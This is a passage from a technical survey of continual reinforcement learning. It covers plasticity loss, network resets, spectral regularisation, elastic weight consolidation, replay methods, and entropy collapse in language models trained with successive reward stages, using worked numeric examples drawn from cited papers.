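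Measurements of plasticity may explain the result with observation noise. In agents that used only resets, the loss of plasticity after each reset shrank until it was negligible. Agents that also used layer normalisation continued to lose plasticity after each reset. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that layer normalisation mainly prevents runaway value estimates and allows some plasticity loss. In their tests, resets alone gave both stable estimates and lasting plasticity, so layer normalisation had little to improve. They ran each combination of settings only five times, and they do not explain why adding layer normalisation made the results worse.

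Results from other settings are also mixed. Yuan and colleagues describe layer normalisation as highly effective in deep reinforcement learning, but Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation increased plasticity loss in supervised learning.

### Spectral regularisation

Spectral regularisation controls the singular values of a layer's weight matrix, which measure how much the layer stretches its input in each independent direction. Very large singular values can make training unstable, and values near zero remove differences between inputs that the network may need later. The method therefore targets large weights, similar features and poor curvature together.

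One version, Parseval regularisation, adds the penalty

λ × ‖WWᵀ − sI‖

where W is the weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, λ sets the strength, s is the target, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a square matrix with singular values d₁, d₂ and so on, this equals

λ × √((d₁² − s)² + (d₂² − s)² + …)

so it is zero only when every singular value equals √s. Unlike L2 regularisation, it penalises values that are too small as well as those that are too large.

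In Han and colleagues' image tests, Parseval regularisation slowed learning on the same two datasets as L2 Init. Their method, FIRE, instead corrects the singular values in a single step when new data arrive. It looks for the matrix closest to W whose singular values are all 1, which is

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

and approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. This keeps the directions the layer has learned and changes only how much it stretches each one. The calculation adds less than 1% to training time.

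Han and colleagues applied FIRE once, halfway through training on three Atari games. It performed better than shrink and perturb in all three. It performed better than a full reset in one game and about as well in the other two.

Han and colleagues also continued training a small language model on a larger set of text. A full reset did worse than no repair, even though the old network had lost some plasticity, because the reset erased so much useful knowledge that having to relearn it outweighed the benefit. FIRE did better than both. They tested it only where the network could still train on its old data, so it may do less well when that data is unavailable.

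### Choosing settings before the reward changes

Every repair has settings to choose, and good values vary widely. McCutcheon and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for continual backpropagation on the friction tasks. The best replacement rate for the ant was 0.003, which is 3,000 times the best rate for the sequence of robot-arm tasks (0.000001), though those tasks used a different learning method.

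Reset timing is similarly uncertain. Nikishin and colleagues recommend between 3 and 10 resets over a training run, though they found that some tasks needed only one. Resetting too often leaves the agent little time to benefit from each new network, and waiting too long lets plasticity decline. The agent may still need resets after it appears to have finished learning. When Maheshwari and colleagues stopped AltNet's resets after 400,000 steps, its performance later declined. They fixed AltNet's reset schedule in advance and left automatic timing to future work.

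These researchers could tune their settings by running the whole experiment several times. A designer who doesn't know the next reward can't do that, so the published results probably overstate how well the repairs would work after an unexpected change in reward.

### A new network can relearn an old reward

Keeping the buffer allows an agent to recover from a reset, but after a reward shift the buffer also contains outdated rewards. Suppose the two-action agent trains for a million steps with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and chooses A 999 times in 1,000. The rewards then swap, but the agent goes on choosing as before for another 200,000 steps. If it has kept every record, the average rewards in its buffer are

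A: 999,000 / 1,198,800 ≈ 0.83

B: 200 / 1,200 ≈ 0.17

If the designer now resets the network, it will regain its plasticity, but it will then learn quickly and accurately from this buffer that A is better and return to its old behaviour. If the agent continued to choose A 999 times in 1,000, the two averages would not meet until a million steps after the swap.

A buffer that held only the latest 100,000 steps would contain no old rewards by then. But a small buffer makes it harder to recover from resets. When Maheshwari and colleagues cut AltNet's buffer from a million steps to 400,000 in a task with a constant reward, its performance fell noticeably. Emptying the buffer and resetting the whole network when the reward shifts would remove all the outdated rewards, but would also erase everything the agent had learned.

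Correcting or erasing only the outdated rewards avoids this choice, but the designer or the agent must know which ones they are.

### Why a repaired network may still miss a better action

In an unobserved shift, every stored reward for B predates the change, so the buffer contains no evidence against the old behaviour. Repairing the network affects how well it learns from its data, but can't supply a reward the agent has never received.

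Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to swing a pole upright, rewarding it only when it succeeded. Without resets, the agent learned nothing, although about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. With resets, it learned to perform almost perfectly from data that included such successes. They conclude that the resets solved an optimisation problem rather than an exploration problem. If none of the stored attempts had succeeded, resets would not have helped, because a new network would have had nothing to learn from either.

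A full reset can still reveal an unobserved shift by accident. A new policy network chooses almost at random, so in the two-action example it would probably try B within a few steps. If reaching the new reward takes a long series of correct actions, random behaviour may never find it. The opportunity also ends once the network has retrained on the old data.

The methods that avoid a collapse remove most of this accidental exploration. In AltNet, a newly reset network acts only after 100,000 updates on data that favour A. Continual backpropagation barely changes the network's output when it replaces a unit, so a policy that almost always chooses A continues to do so. Weight penalties may keep a policy somewhat broader, but like an entropy bonus, they don't direct the agent to the actions it knows least about. So after an unobserved shift, the agent still needs an exploration method that makes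 it try B.

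## Keeping the old behaviour while learning the new one

An agent that learns to earn a new reward may forget how to earn the old one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that this "catastrophic forgetting" happens because training on a new task changes the parameters that mattered for the old one.

A network that forgets old tasks can still learn a new one well, unlike a network that has lost plasticity. But preventing either problem can cause the other. Freezing every parameter stops forgetting but also stops learning, while starting each task with a new network keeps plasticity high but erases every earlier skill.

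An agent can score poorly on an old task without having forgotten it. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that an agent may still have a skill but fail to use it when needed. They also describe a "stability gap", in which the score on an old task drops sharply when training on a new one begins, then partly recovers. Tests run only at the end of each task would miss that drop.

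### Measuring retention and adaptation

Suppose an agent trains on several tasks in turn, with scores between 0 and 1. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use three standard measures:

- Average performance is the agent's final score, averaged over all the tasks.
- Forgetting is the agent's score on a task just after training on it, minus its final score on that task, averaged over all the tasks.
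- Forward transfer compares learning speed with the fresh-agent baseline. For each task it equals (a − f) / (1 − f), where a is the agent's average score while it trains on the task and f is the fresh agent's.

Two agents can have the same average performance for opposite reasons. In this example, both learn task 1 equally well and then train on task 2, where an agent starting from scratch would average 0.5 during training.

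| | Agent that retains | Agent that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, just after training on it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Task 1, final score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Task 2, average during training | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Task 2, final score | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average performance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forgetting | 0 | 0.3 |
| Forward transfer on task 2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent can have low forgetting because it never learned much. Average performance plus forgetting equals the agent's average score just after it trained on each task. This is 0.6 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second, so the first had less to forget.

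### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to protect the parameters that an old task depends on. After learning task A, the network trains on task B by minimising

L_B(θ) + sum of (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ_A,i is its value at the end of task A. F_i, taken from the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the error on task A would rise if that parameter changed. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much task A matters compared with task B. The penalty resembles L2 Init, but it pulls parameters towards their trained values instead of their random starting values.

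Suppose a parameter is at 0 after task A, and task B alone would move it to 1, with L_B = (θ − 1)²/2. With the penalty, the parameter settles at

θ = 1 / (1 + λF)

| Penalty strength λ | Important for task A (F = 1) | Unimportant for task A (F = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

At λ = 10, the important parameter hardly moves, while the unimportant one can change almost freely. At λ = 1,000, both stay close to their old values.

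The penalty can also slow the network down without stopping it. Suppose task B needs two parameters, both starting at 0, to add up to 1. Only one of them matters for task A. Without a penalty, both parameters move to 0.5, which damages task A. With a very strong penalty, only the unimportant parameter moves, so the network still learns task B completely but takes twice as long. If both parameters mattered for task A, with F = 1 for each, their sum would stop at 2/(2 + λ), which is about 0.17 for a penalty strength of λ = 10.

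Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every parameter reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and still did well on the old ones. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs learning on new tasks.

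Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They capped the score for each game at 1, the human level. An ordinary agent's total stayed below 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. The EWC agents also had help from a module that recognised the current game, a separate replay buffer for each game and a few parameters specific to each game.

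An agent can tell which old behaviour to use in each Atari game because the games look different from one another, but after a reward shift, the situations look the same as before. The parameters with the largest F may then be those that produce the outdated behaviour, and EWC would protect them.

### Replaying old experience

An agent can also retain a skill by continuing to train on old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that this requires storing more data as the number of tasks grows. Stored data can also preserve outdated rewards, as it did for the robot with the red cubes.

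Meinert and colleagues describe CLEAR, a method by Rolnick and colleagues in which the agent learns on-policy from current experience. On old experience, it also trains its network to reproduce the actions it used to choose. In tests that cycled through several tasks, CLEAR kept its earlier skills and learned an additional task about as quickly late in training as early on. The tests didn't show whether it could give up a behaviour that had become wrong.

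Another method, CORe3, suits reward shifts better because it stores a model of the old reward instead of old experience. The agent uses this model to estimate what its current experience would have earned under the old reward, and keeps training on both rewards. This works only if the agent's current experience still covers what the old task needs.

### A slow estimate and a fast correction

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, divide each value estimate into two parts:

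value = permanent part + transient part

The transient part learns quickly from current rewards, while the permanent part moves slowly towards the sum of the two parts and so learns what the tasks have in common. When the task changes, the agent resets the transient part to zero and starts from the permanent part. Anand and Precup prove that, for a fixed policy, the permanent part converges to the average of the true values across tasks. This average is also the starting point with the lowest expected squared error on the next task.

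Suppose the rewards for actions A and B alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal time on each. The permanent estimate settles at 0.5 for both actions. If the agent tries A after a swap and gets 0, a step size of 0.1 lowers A's estimate to 0.45, below B's 0.5, so the agent switches after one failure. An ordinary learner would start with estimates of 1 for A and 0 for B. Repeated zeros would bring A's estimate close to 0 but never below B's, so the learner would need to explore before it could switch.

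Another version of the agent doesn't need to know when the task changes. It updates the permanent part at fixed intervals and shrinks the transient part instead of resetting it. Anand and Precup tested this version in JellyBeanWorld, an endless grid of coloured items, and changed the items' rewards every 150,000 steps. It earned more reward than DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, even though its two networks together had no more parameters than DQN's one. A large replay buffer made DQN worse because the old records in it were out of date.

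The permanent part is a good starting point for the next task, but it may not perform old tasks well by itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three simplified Atari games and scored the permanent part alone. It averaged 0.39 on *Breakout* and zero on the other two, whereas an ordinary DQN that kept training averaged 10.62 on *Breakout*.

### FAME: storing skills in a second network

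Sun, Zhang and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Alberta, designed a framework called FAME whose slow network does store usable skills. A "fast learner" learns the current task, and a "meta learner" collects the results:

1. When a new task begins, briefly test three policies: the previous fast learner, the meta learner and a random network.
2. Start the fast learner from the policy that earns the most reward, and train it on the new task.
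3. Save some of the states it visits near the end of training, with the actions it chooses there.
4. Train the meta learner to reproduce the saved actions from every task so far.

The states that an old policy visited most have the most influence in step 4. The saved data were about 1% or 2% of the training data in the experiments. When a simplified Atari game returned, the agent started from the meta learner 95.1% of the time. For unfamiliar games, it more often started from a random network.

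The table shows results for sequences of ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. PackNet is an older method that reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes that part. The two versions of FAME vary in how they measure the difference between policies.

| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Sum: score just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each task | 0.093 | 0.710 | 0.803 | 0 |
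| One network, trained throughout | 0.037 | 0.427 | 0.464 | −0.265 |
| PackNet | 0.491 | 0 | 0.491 | −0.194 |
| FAME-KL | 0.733 | 0.073 | 0.806 | 0.022 |
| FAME-WD | 0.767 | 0.023 | 0.790 | −0.003 |

The single network appears to forget less than the new networks, but only because it had learned less. Its negative forward transfer also shows that earlier training made later tasks harder to learn. PackNet forgot nothing but learned new tasks poorly. FAME kept nearly everything and learned new tasks about as fast as a fresh agent, so earlier training didn't hold it back but gave it almost no head start.

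Old skills gave a larger head start when tasks were similar. Over ten versions of the Atari game *Space Invaders*, FAME's forward transfer was 0.63. An ordinary agent that kept training did as well, at 0.65, but its average performance was 0.61, compared with 0.96 for FAME. These results come from only three runs.

FAME needs to know when each task begins, and its initial test can miss some changes in reward. Suppose the reward for A stays at 1 and the reward for B rises to 2. A random policy would average 1.5, so FAME would choose it over the old policy and soon discover B. But if B stood for a long series of correct actions, a random policy would almost never complete it. The old policy would then score higher, and FAME would start from that policy, whose narrow behaviour keeps it from finding the new reward.

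### Plastic and stable critics

*Resolving the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Reinforcement Learning via Complementary Continual Critics* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics, which are networks that estimate the value of the agent's actions. Both learn the same task, but one uses continual backpropagation to stay plastic and the other uses EWC to stay stable. A further module combines their estimates, weighting each critic according to what the agent currently sees.

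According to a summary on Paper Notes, an agent with two plastic critics learned well at first but became unstable, and one with two stable critics improved slowly. An agent with one of each did better than either. On four difficult simulated control tasks, adding the method to an existing agent raised the average score from 813.5 to 857.0. Most of that gain came from one task, in which the agent turns an object with a finger.

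The rewards in these tasks stay the same, so the results show only that stability can help while an agent is still learning its first reward. The stable critic may not help after a reward shift, when some of the values it protects would be wrong. *Mitigating the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Adaptive Train Scheduling* (Jaziri, Künzel and Ramesh, 2026) similarly combines EWC with adjustable activation functions that keep the network plastic. Its agent learned a planned series of related skills more efficiently than agents trained with the comparison methods.

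### Gradual change and successor features

Stability may matter more when the environment changes gradually. Chua and colleagues trained four kinds of simulated robot and changed each robot's mass every ten episodes so that it followed a noisy wave. They compared methods that protect old knowledge with methods that renew the network, by continual backpropagation or by resetting its last layer halfway through training. The protective methods did better, and continual backpropagation failed completely on the humanoid robot.

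The best method overall applied synaptic consolidation to successor features, the predictions of future events that an agent keeps separate from their rewards. Synaptic consolidation keeps a chain of copies of the network's parameters. Only the first copy learns directly from experience. After each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours:

change in copy k = c × (copy k−1 − copy k) + d × (copy k+1 − copy k)

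The coefficients c and d shrink along the chain, so each copy changes about a quarter as fast as the one before it. A brief change in the environment affects only the first few copies, which then pull the first copy back towards its earlier values. A lasting change gradually reaches the slower copies too.

Chains with six or nine copies worked better than chains with three. The other methods still did worse when their networks were made larger, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the result. When the robot's mass changed only slightly, consolidating ordinary action values worked better than consolidating successor features.

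The wave repeatedly brought the robots back to similar masses, so old knowledge became useful again. Synaptic consolidation still helped in tests with irregular changes, although its advantage with successor features was smaller for the two most complex robots. Chua and colleagues ran each experiment only five times and did not measure plasticity directly. The reset method may also have been at a disadvantage because it renewed the network only once during training.

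Most of these experiments changed how the robot moved and left the rewards alone, but one test reversed the rewards. An agent in a building with slippery floors earned 1 for reaching a green box and −1 for reaching a yellow one, then the opposite, and was given each version twice. The protective methods again beat the reset method. The test favoured retaining old knowledge, because the agent could reuse what it knew about moving around the building and because the first reward later returned.

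### When the same situation needs a different action

If an old reward never returns, protecting the old behaviour can help only where part of it is still useful. Denker and Gepperth's robot had to stop avoiding a red cube and start touching it. They call this kind of problem reward-incremental learning, in which the agent sees the same thing as before but the value of its actions has changed.

A compromise between remembering and forgetting did not work well. With a buffer of 15,000 steps, exactly enough for three tasks, the robot averaged 12.9 out of about 18 on the new red-cube task and 3.0 out of about 8 on the old one. Its score on the new red-cube task rose to 15.4 after a further task with a green cube. By then, the buffer had discarded all records from the first task, which probably helped. Extra training may also have contributed, because a robot with a buffer large enough to keep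 everything also improved, by about 2 points.

Denker and Gepperth propose a method called adiabatic replay, in which a frozen copy of the old model generates training examples similar to what the robot currently sees. They report that it adapts quickly and forgets less. But its 15 published scores are identical to those for the ordinary method with its three smaller buffers, so they don't support the claimed advantage.

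An agent can keep both behaviours if it has a way to tell which one to use. Meinert and colleagues describe a method by Kessler and colleagues that gives each task its own set of output layers, or "head". During later tests, the agent uses the rewards it receives to select the right head. This preserves contradictory policies, but every new task adds another head. The method also requires the start of each new task to be identified during training.

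Recent rewards can be the cue. Suppose the two-action agent's rule is to repeat an action that has just paid 1 and switch after a 0. When the rewards swap between A and B, the agent loses one reward and then chooses correctly, without changing any parameters. Caccia and colleagues' 3RL, another method that Meinert and colleagues discuss, uses a network with memory to learn more complicated rules of this kind. The rule fails in an unobserved shift because A still pays 1, so the agent keeps choosing it.

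### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

An agent can't satisfy two contradictory rewards without a cue that shows which one applies. Suppose A is correct under the old reward and B under the new one, and the agent chooses B with probability p. It scores 1 − p on the old task and p on the new one, so its average score is always 0.5. A larger network or a better learning rule can't change this. With the cue, the agent can score 1 on both.

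Learning quickly can also conflict with remembering without a neural network. Anand and Precup point out that this happens even in a table with one value per state. An agent that averages over all its experience has imprecise estimates for the current task, while one that follows recent rewards overwrites what it learned before. Using two tables that learn at different speeds reduces the conflict, so part of the trade-off comes from using a single estimate for both purposes.

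When two tasks don't contradict each other, a network may be able to solve both and still forget the old one. In the EWC example with two parameters, setting the one that matters for the old task to 0 and the other to 1 solves both tasks. Ordinary training moves both to 0.5 because the new data doesn't show which parameter matters for the old task. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly argues that many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, so a network can change internally without losing what it has learned.

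Other papers describe tighter limits on what a single network can do. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calls the trade-off between retention and new learning unavoidable for neural networks. It finds that making a network larger stops helping once training changes its internal features beyond a certain degree. *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (Chakraborty and Raghavan, 2025) argues that a network, whatever its design or training method, becomes less able to represent new tasks when they differ from earlier ones.

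Some of the conflict comes from protecting behaviour too broadly. *CRL-VLA* (2026), which studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions, explains that common methods limit how far a policy can change in every situation. This protects the old tasks but also restricts learning on the new one. A designer could apply the limit only in situations that belong to old tasks. After a reward shift, however, the old and new tasks share situations, so the agent would again need a cue to tell the tasks apart.

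Using separate networks or heads avoids much of the interference but requires more memory and computation. Meinert and colleagues caution that storing all past experience or adding a model for every task only shifts the difficulty to these resources. An agent with fixed resources eventually has to decide which skills to keep.

Even an agent that never forgot and never lost plasticity might not match one that learned all its tasks together. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) proposes that seeing different data at the same time helps a network generalise. In its experiments, training on all the batches at once helped even when they came from the same source and so did not conflict.

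## Language models trained on one reward and then another

Developers train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict a large body of text (pre-training), then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then is rewarded for its own answers (reinforcement learning). Some models go through several rounds of reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics and then on using software, and each round starts from the parameters produced by the last. The questions usually change too, so a new round rarely changes only the reward. But the model may still forget earlier skills, and it may learn the next task less well than if it had skipped the earlier round.

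### Why entropy falls

A language model's actions are the tokens it writes, so its policy entropy describes its choice of the next token. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a policy gradient update changes this entropy. For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each token,

change in entropy ≈ −α × sum of π(a)² × A(a) × L(a)

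where α is the learning rate, A(a) is the token's advantage, and L(a) is log π(a) minus the policy's average log probability. L is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens with positive advantages are already the likely ones, and rises when they are unlikely.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.802. One token has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The learning rate is 0.1.

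| Probability of the rewarded token | Its advantage | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | −0.0099 |
| 20% | 0.8 | +0.0066 |
| 10% | 0.9 | +0.0032 |

The entropy increases in the last two rows are temporary, because more training lowers entropy again once the rewarded token becomes the most likely. In a real model the tokens also share parameters, so the full formula weights each pair of tokens by the inner product of their gradients, which also measures interference.

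Pre-trained models often start in the situation shown in the first row, because many of their most likely answers are already correct. GRPO, the standard method for training on checkable answers, tends to speed up the fall by making several updates on each batch of answers.

In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar explanation on three models. During training, they skipped every token in a correct answer to which the model already gave a probability of at least 99%. Entropy then rose in all three models, but fell when they trained on every token. Because a continual rise can also make training unstable, their final method skips these tokens only while entropy is below a target.

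Random sampling is another cause of entropy loss. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and a chance run of samples moves it to 60% and 40%. Each answer is equally likely to gain, so the average probability of each is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever gains. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples loses entropy on average even if every answer earns the same reward. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards reduces the noise from sampling, and it slowed entropy loss in the paper's experiments.

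Lower entropy does not always mean that a model has fewer ways to be right. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of whole answers into

entropy = entropy of being right or wrong + accuracy × entropy of correct answers + (1 − accuracy) × entropy of wrong answers

In these experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If correct answers have an entropy of 20 and wrong answers 60, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers total entropy from 52.5 to 28.5, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. After the reward changes, however, the model may need some of the answers that used to be wrong, so losing them could still slow its learning.

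### DAPO and REPO

Under its usual setting, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by 20% during training on one batch of answers. This limit, called clipping, is relative to the token's starting probability, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%.

DAPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. If no update overshoots the limit, a token that starts at a probability of 0.1% needs at least 26 batches to reach 50% with DAPO, compared with 35 with symmetric clipping. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability stays within DAPO's limits, entropy can fall by at most 20% per batch but rise by up to 28%.

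DAPO can also raise entropy too far. When Petrenko and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, DAPO's best checkpoint had about six times the starting entropy and solved 43% of the problems in the 2024 AIME contest. GRPO's best checkpoint had 40% more entropy than at the start and solved 51%. Their variant, ADAPO, therefore adjusts the upper limit between 20% and 32% to keep entropy near its starting level.

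They also propose REPO, which changes the advantages instead of the limits. The version they tested multiplies each token's advantage by

- 1 − ζ log π(a) if the advantage is positive
- 1 + ζ log π(a) if the advantage is negative

where ζ sets the strength. At the highest setting they allow, ζ = 0.05, a token with a probability of 1% gets 23% more credit in a successful answer and 23% less blame in a failed one. A token with a probability of 99% gets almost the same update as before. Like Delightful Policy Gradient, REPO thus favours rare successes and plays down rare failures.

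REPO doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting level and halves ζ when entropy is above it. If halving is not enough, ζ becomes negative and pushes entropy down. An ordinary entropy bonus with a fixed strength can't adapt this way.

### Mathematics, then tool use

Petrenko and colleagues tested whether preserving entropy helps a model learn a second task. They used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and two kinds of training:

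- In competition mathematics, the model trained on 563 problems and earned a reward for each correct final answer. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.
- In tool use, the model trained on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps that it operates by writing code. The reward was the share of automatic checks that the result passed. AppWorld has a normal test set and a harder "challenge" set.

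The table shows the results after training on only one task. Each pair of scores is for AIME 2024 and 2025, or for AppWorld's normal and challenge tests. The scores are averages over three runs, and the entropy changes are for the best checkpoints.

| Method | Mathematics | Entropy change | Tool use | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45% / 32% | −47% | 46% / 21% | −64% |
| DAPO | 43% / 32% | +158% | 51% / 28% | +40% |
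| REPO | 45% / 34% | +91% | 49% / 25% | −9% |

Petrenko and colleagues then took the best checkpoint from each method and trained it on the other task, again averaging over three random seeds. Whichever task came first, the GRPO models did worse in the second stage than the DAPO and REPO models. The researchers attribute this to entropy collapse, which left the GRPO models unable to explore. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over a full training run, but the second stage started from its best checkpoints, which had lost between about half and two-thirds.

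The three methods had scored about equally in mathematics, so those scores did not predict that the GRPO model would do worse at tool use afterwards. But GRPO was also worse at tool use without the mathematics training, so the method may explain part of the difference. Training on tool use first and mathematics second gives stronger evidence that earlier training did harm, because GRPO had matched the other methods at mathematics when it started from the original model.

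The experiment compares the methods only with one another, so it does not show how much more slowly each model learned the second task than a model trained only on that task. The methods also differ in more than entropy. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same GRPO checkpoint on the second task, one with GRPO and the other with REPO, and do the same with the original model.

How quickly entropy falls under each training method also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-32B is an older model that already solved nearly 40% of the normal AppWorld tests before training. It lost entropy quickly when trained with RLOO, a simpler method that makes only one update per batch, but not with methods like GRPO. The Qwen3 models, in contrast, had generally kept more entropy with RLOO than with GRPO.

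### Entropy lost to rounding

Some of the reported entropy collapse may have come from rounding errors. Many systems train language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. To apply the clipping limits, the software calculates the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one by subtracting their logarithms and taking the exponential of the difference. The logarithm of a 0.7% probability is close to −5, and BF16 rounds numbers of that size to the nearest 1/32.

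Rounding errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, but they do not cancel out after the exponential. For example, e^0.1 is 1.105 and e^−0.1 is 0.905, which average 1.005 rather than 1. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the software therefore overestimates the ratio of new to old probability on average. Tokens that are becoming more likely reach the upper limit too early, and tokens that are becoming less likely reach the lower limit too late. DAPO deliberately introduces the opposite asymmetry.

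The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but it had a large effect when combined with the training format. When Petrenko and colleagues stopped rounding the logarithms and also trained in FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. When entropy collapses, it is therefore worth checking the arithmetic before changing the training method.

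### Mathematics and chat

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) came closer to using a fresh-agent baseline in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and then on general chat, or in the reverse order, and compared each result with the same model trained only on the second task. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a separate model scored the chat answers.

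Training on one task first lowered the final score on the second, whether mathematics or chat came first. Cai and colleagues call this effect "rigidity". The model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat, while the one trained on chat and then mathematics scored 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a model trained only on mathematics. The two scores come from different benchmarks, so the sizes of these drops are not strictly comparable.

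Changes in entropy are a plausible explanation. Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training, so a model that learned mathematics first began chat training with a narrower policy. Cai and colleagues recommend training first on the task that keeps entropy high. But training on chat first, which did less harm to later learning, caused more forgetting, because mathematics training sharply reduced the chat score while chat training did less damage to mathematics. Overall, starting with chat gave only slightly better results.

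Training on both tasks at once did not remove the conflict, because the gradients from mathematics and chat often pointed in opposing directions. Cai and colleagues reduced it with gradient surgery, which removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), their sum is (0, 1), which doesn't improve the first task. Surgery changes them to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the new sum of (0.5, 1.5) improves both. Applying this separately to each part of the network raised average scores by more than 4 points over ordinary mixed training. However, the method requires both rewards at once, so it can't prepare a model for a reward chosen later.

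### When narrow training speeds up later learning

In a partly contrary result, training small models on one reward made them learn the next task faster. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a text game in which the model chose A or B twice. The "contingent" copy earned a reward 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time after any other answer. The "yoked" copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Schulz took the design from animal experiments in which two animals receive the same shocks but only one can stop them.

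The copies began from a model that had already learned to answer B and then A. Over 64 updates, the contingent copies answered B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies did so in 634. Choosing B first carried a small penalty, so the yoked copies mostly learned to avoid it.

Schulz then kept only the networks' weights and trained each copy on a new version of the game, with different symbols in place of A and B. Over 32 updates, the contingent copies gained 4.02 points (of 0.01 each) more in expected net reward, which is reward minus costs, than their twins. They gained more in all eight pairs. Both groups ended close to the maximum, so they differed in how fast they learned.

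The new game had four possible targets, and each copy learned each target in a separate run:

- **The same rule:** The contingent copies had their largest advantage here, 5.39 points, which practice alone might explain.
- **The same symbol twice:** There were two such targets, and the contingent copies were less likely than their twins to give the right answer at first, by 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points. After four updates, they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21.
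- **The reversed rule:** The advantage was at least 3.27 points in the first eight pairs. In a replication with eight other starting models, it was only 0.61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.82.

The advantage in the replication averaged 3.02 points across all four targets, so the general result held up much better than the result for the reversed rule. The reversed rule was also a poor test of relearning, because every copy had practised that order of answers in a second game throughout the first stage and already gave the right answer often.

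Schulz also trained reference copies on the second game alone, without any reward learning. The contingent copies, whose rewards depended on their answers, gained 3.81 points more than the references. The yoked copies, whose rewards did not depend on their answers, gained about as much as the references, so those rewards did little harm. Much of the benefit of contingent rewards came from practising consistent answers, since copies that only imitated the contingent copies' answers gained 3.35 points more than the references.

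To remove the difference in practice between the two copies, a second experiment trained both on the same prewritten answers and gave them the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy later learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, with an average advantage of 8.67 percentage points.

These results are compatible with those of Petrenko and colleagues, because Schulz's tests did not require exploration. In the first experiment, each test update used the exact expected reward, calculated from the probabilities of all four possible answers. In the second, the model trained directly on the correct answer. A model could therefore learn from the right answer even if it almost never tried it, whereas Petrenko and colleagues' models had to find good answers by sampling. The new game also looked different from the old one, so no copy had to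 give up a habit in the situation where the habit had formed.

The models were small, with 0.6 billion parameters in most runs and 1.7 billion in one replication. Schulz trained only part of each network, and the first stage was short and rewarded a rule the model already knew. Longer training might cause the loss of plasticity that other networks show after many tasks, or make the policy so narrow that any gain in plasticity would no longer help.

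### Too many demonstrations before reinforcement learning

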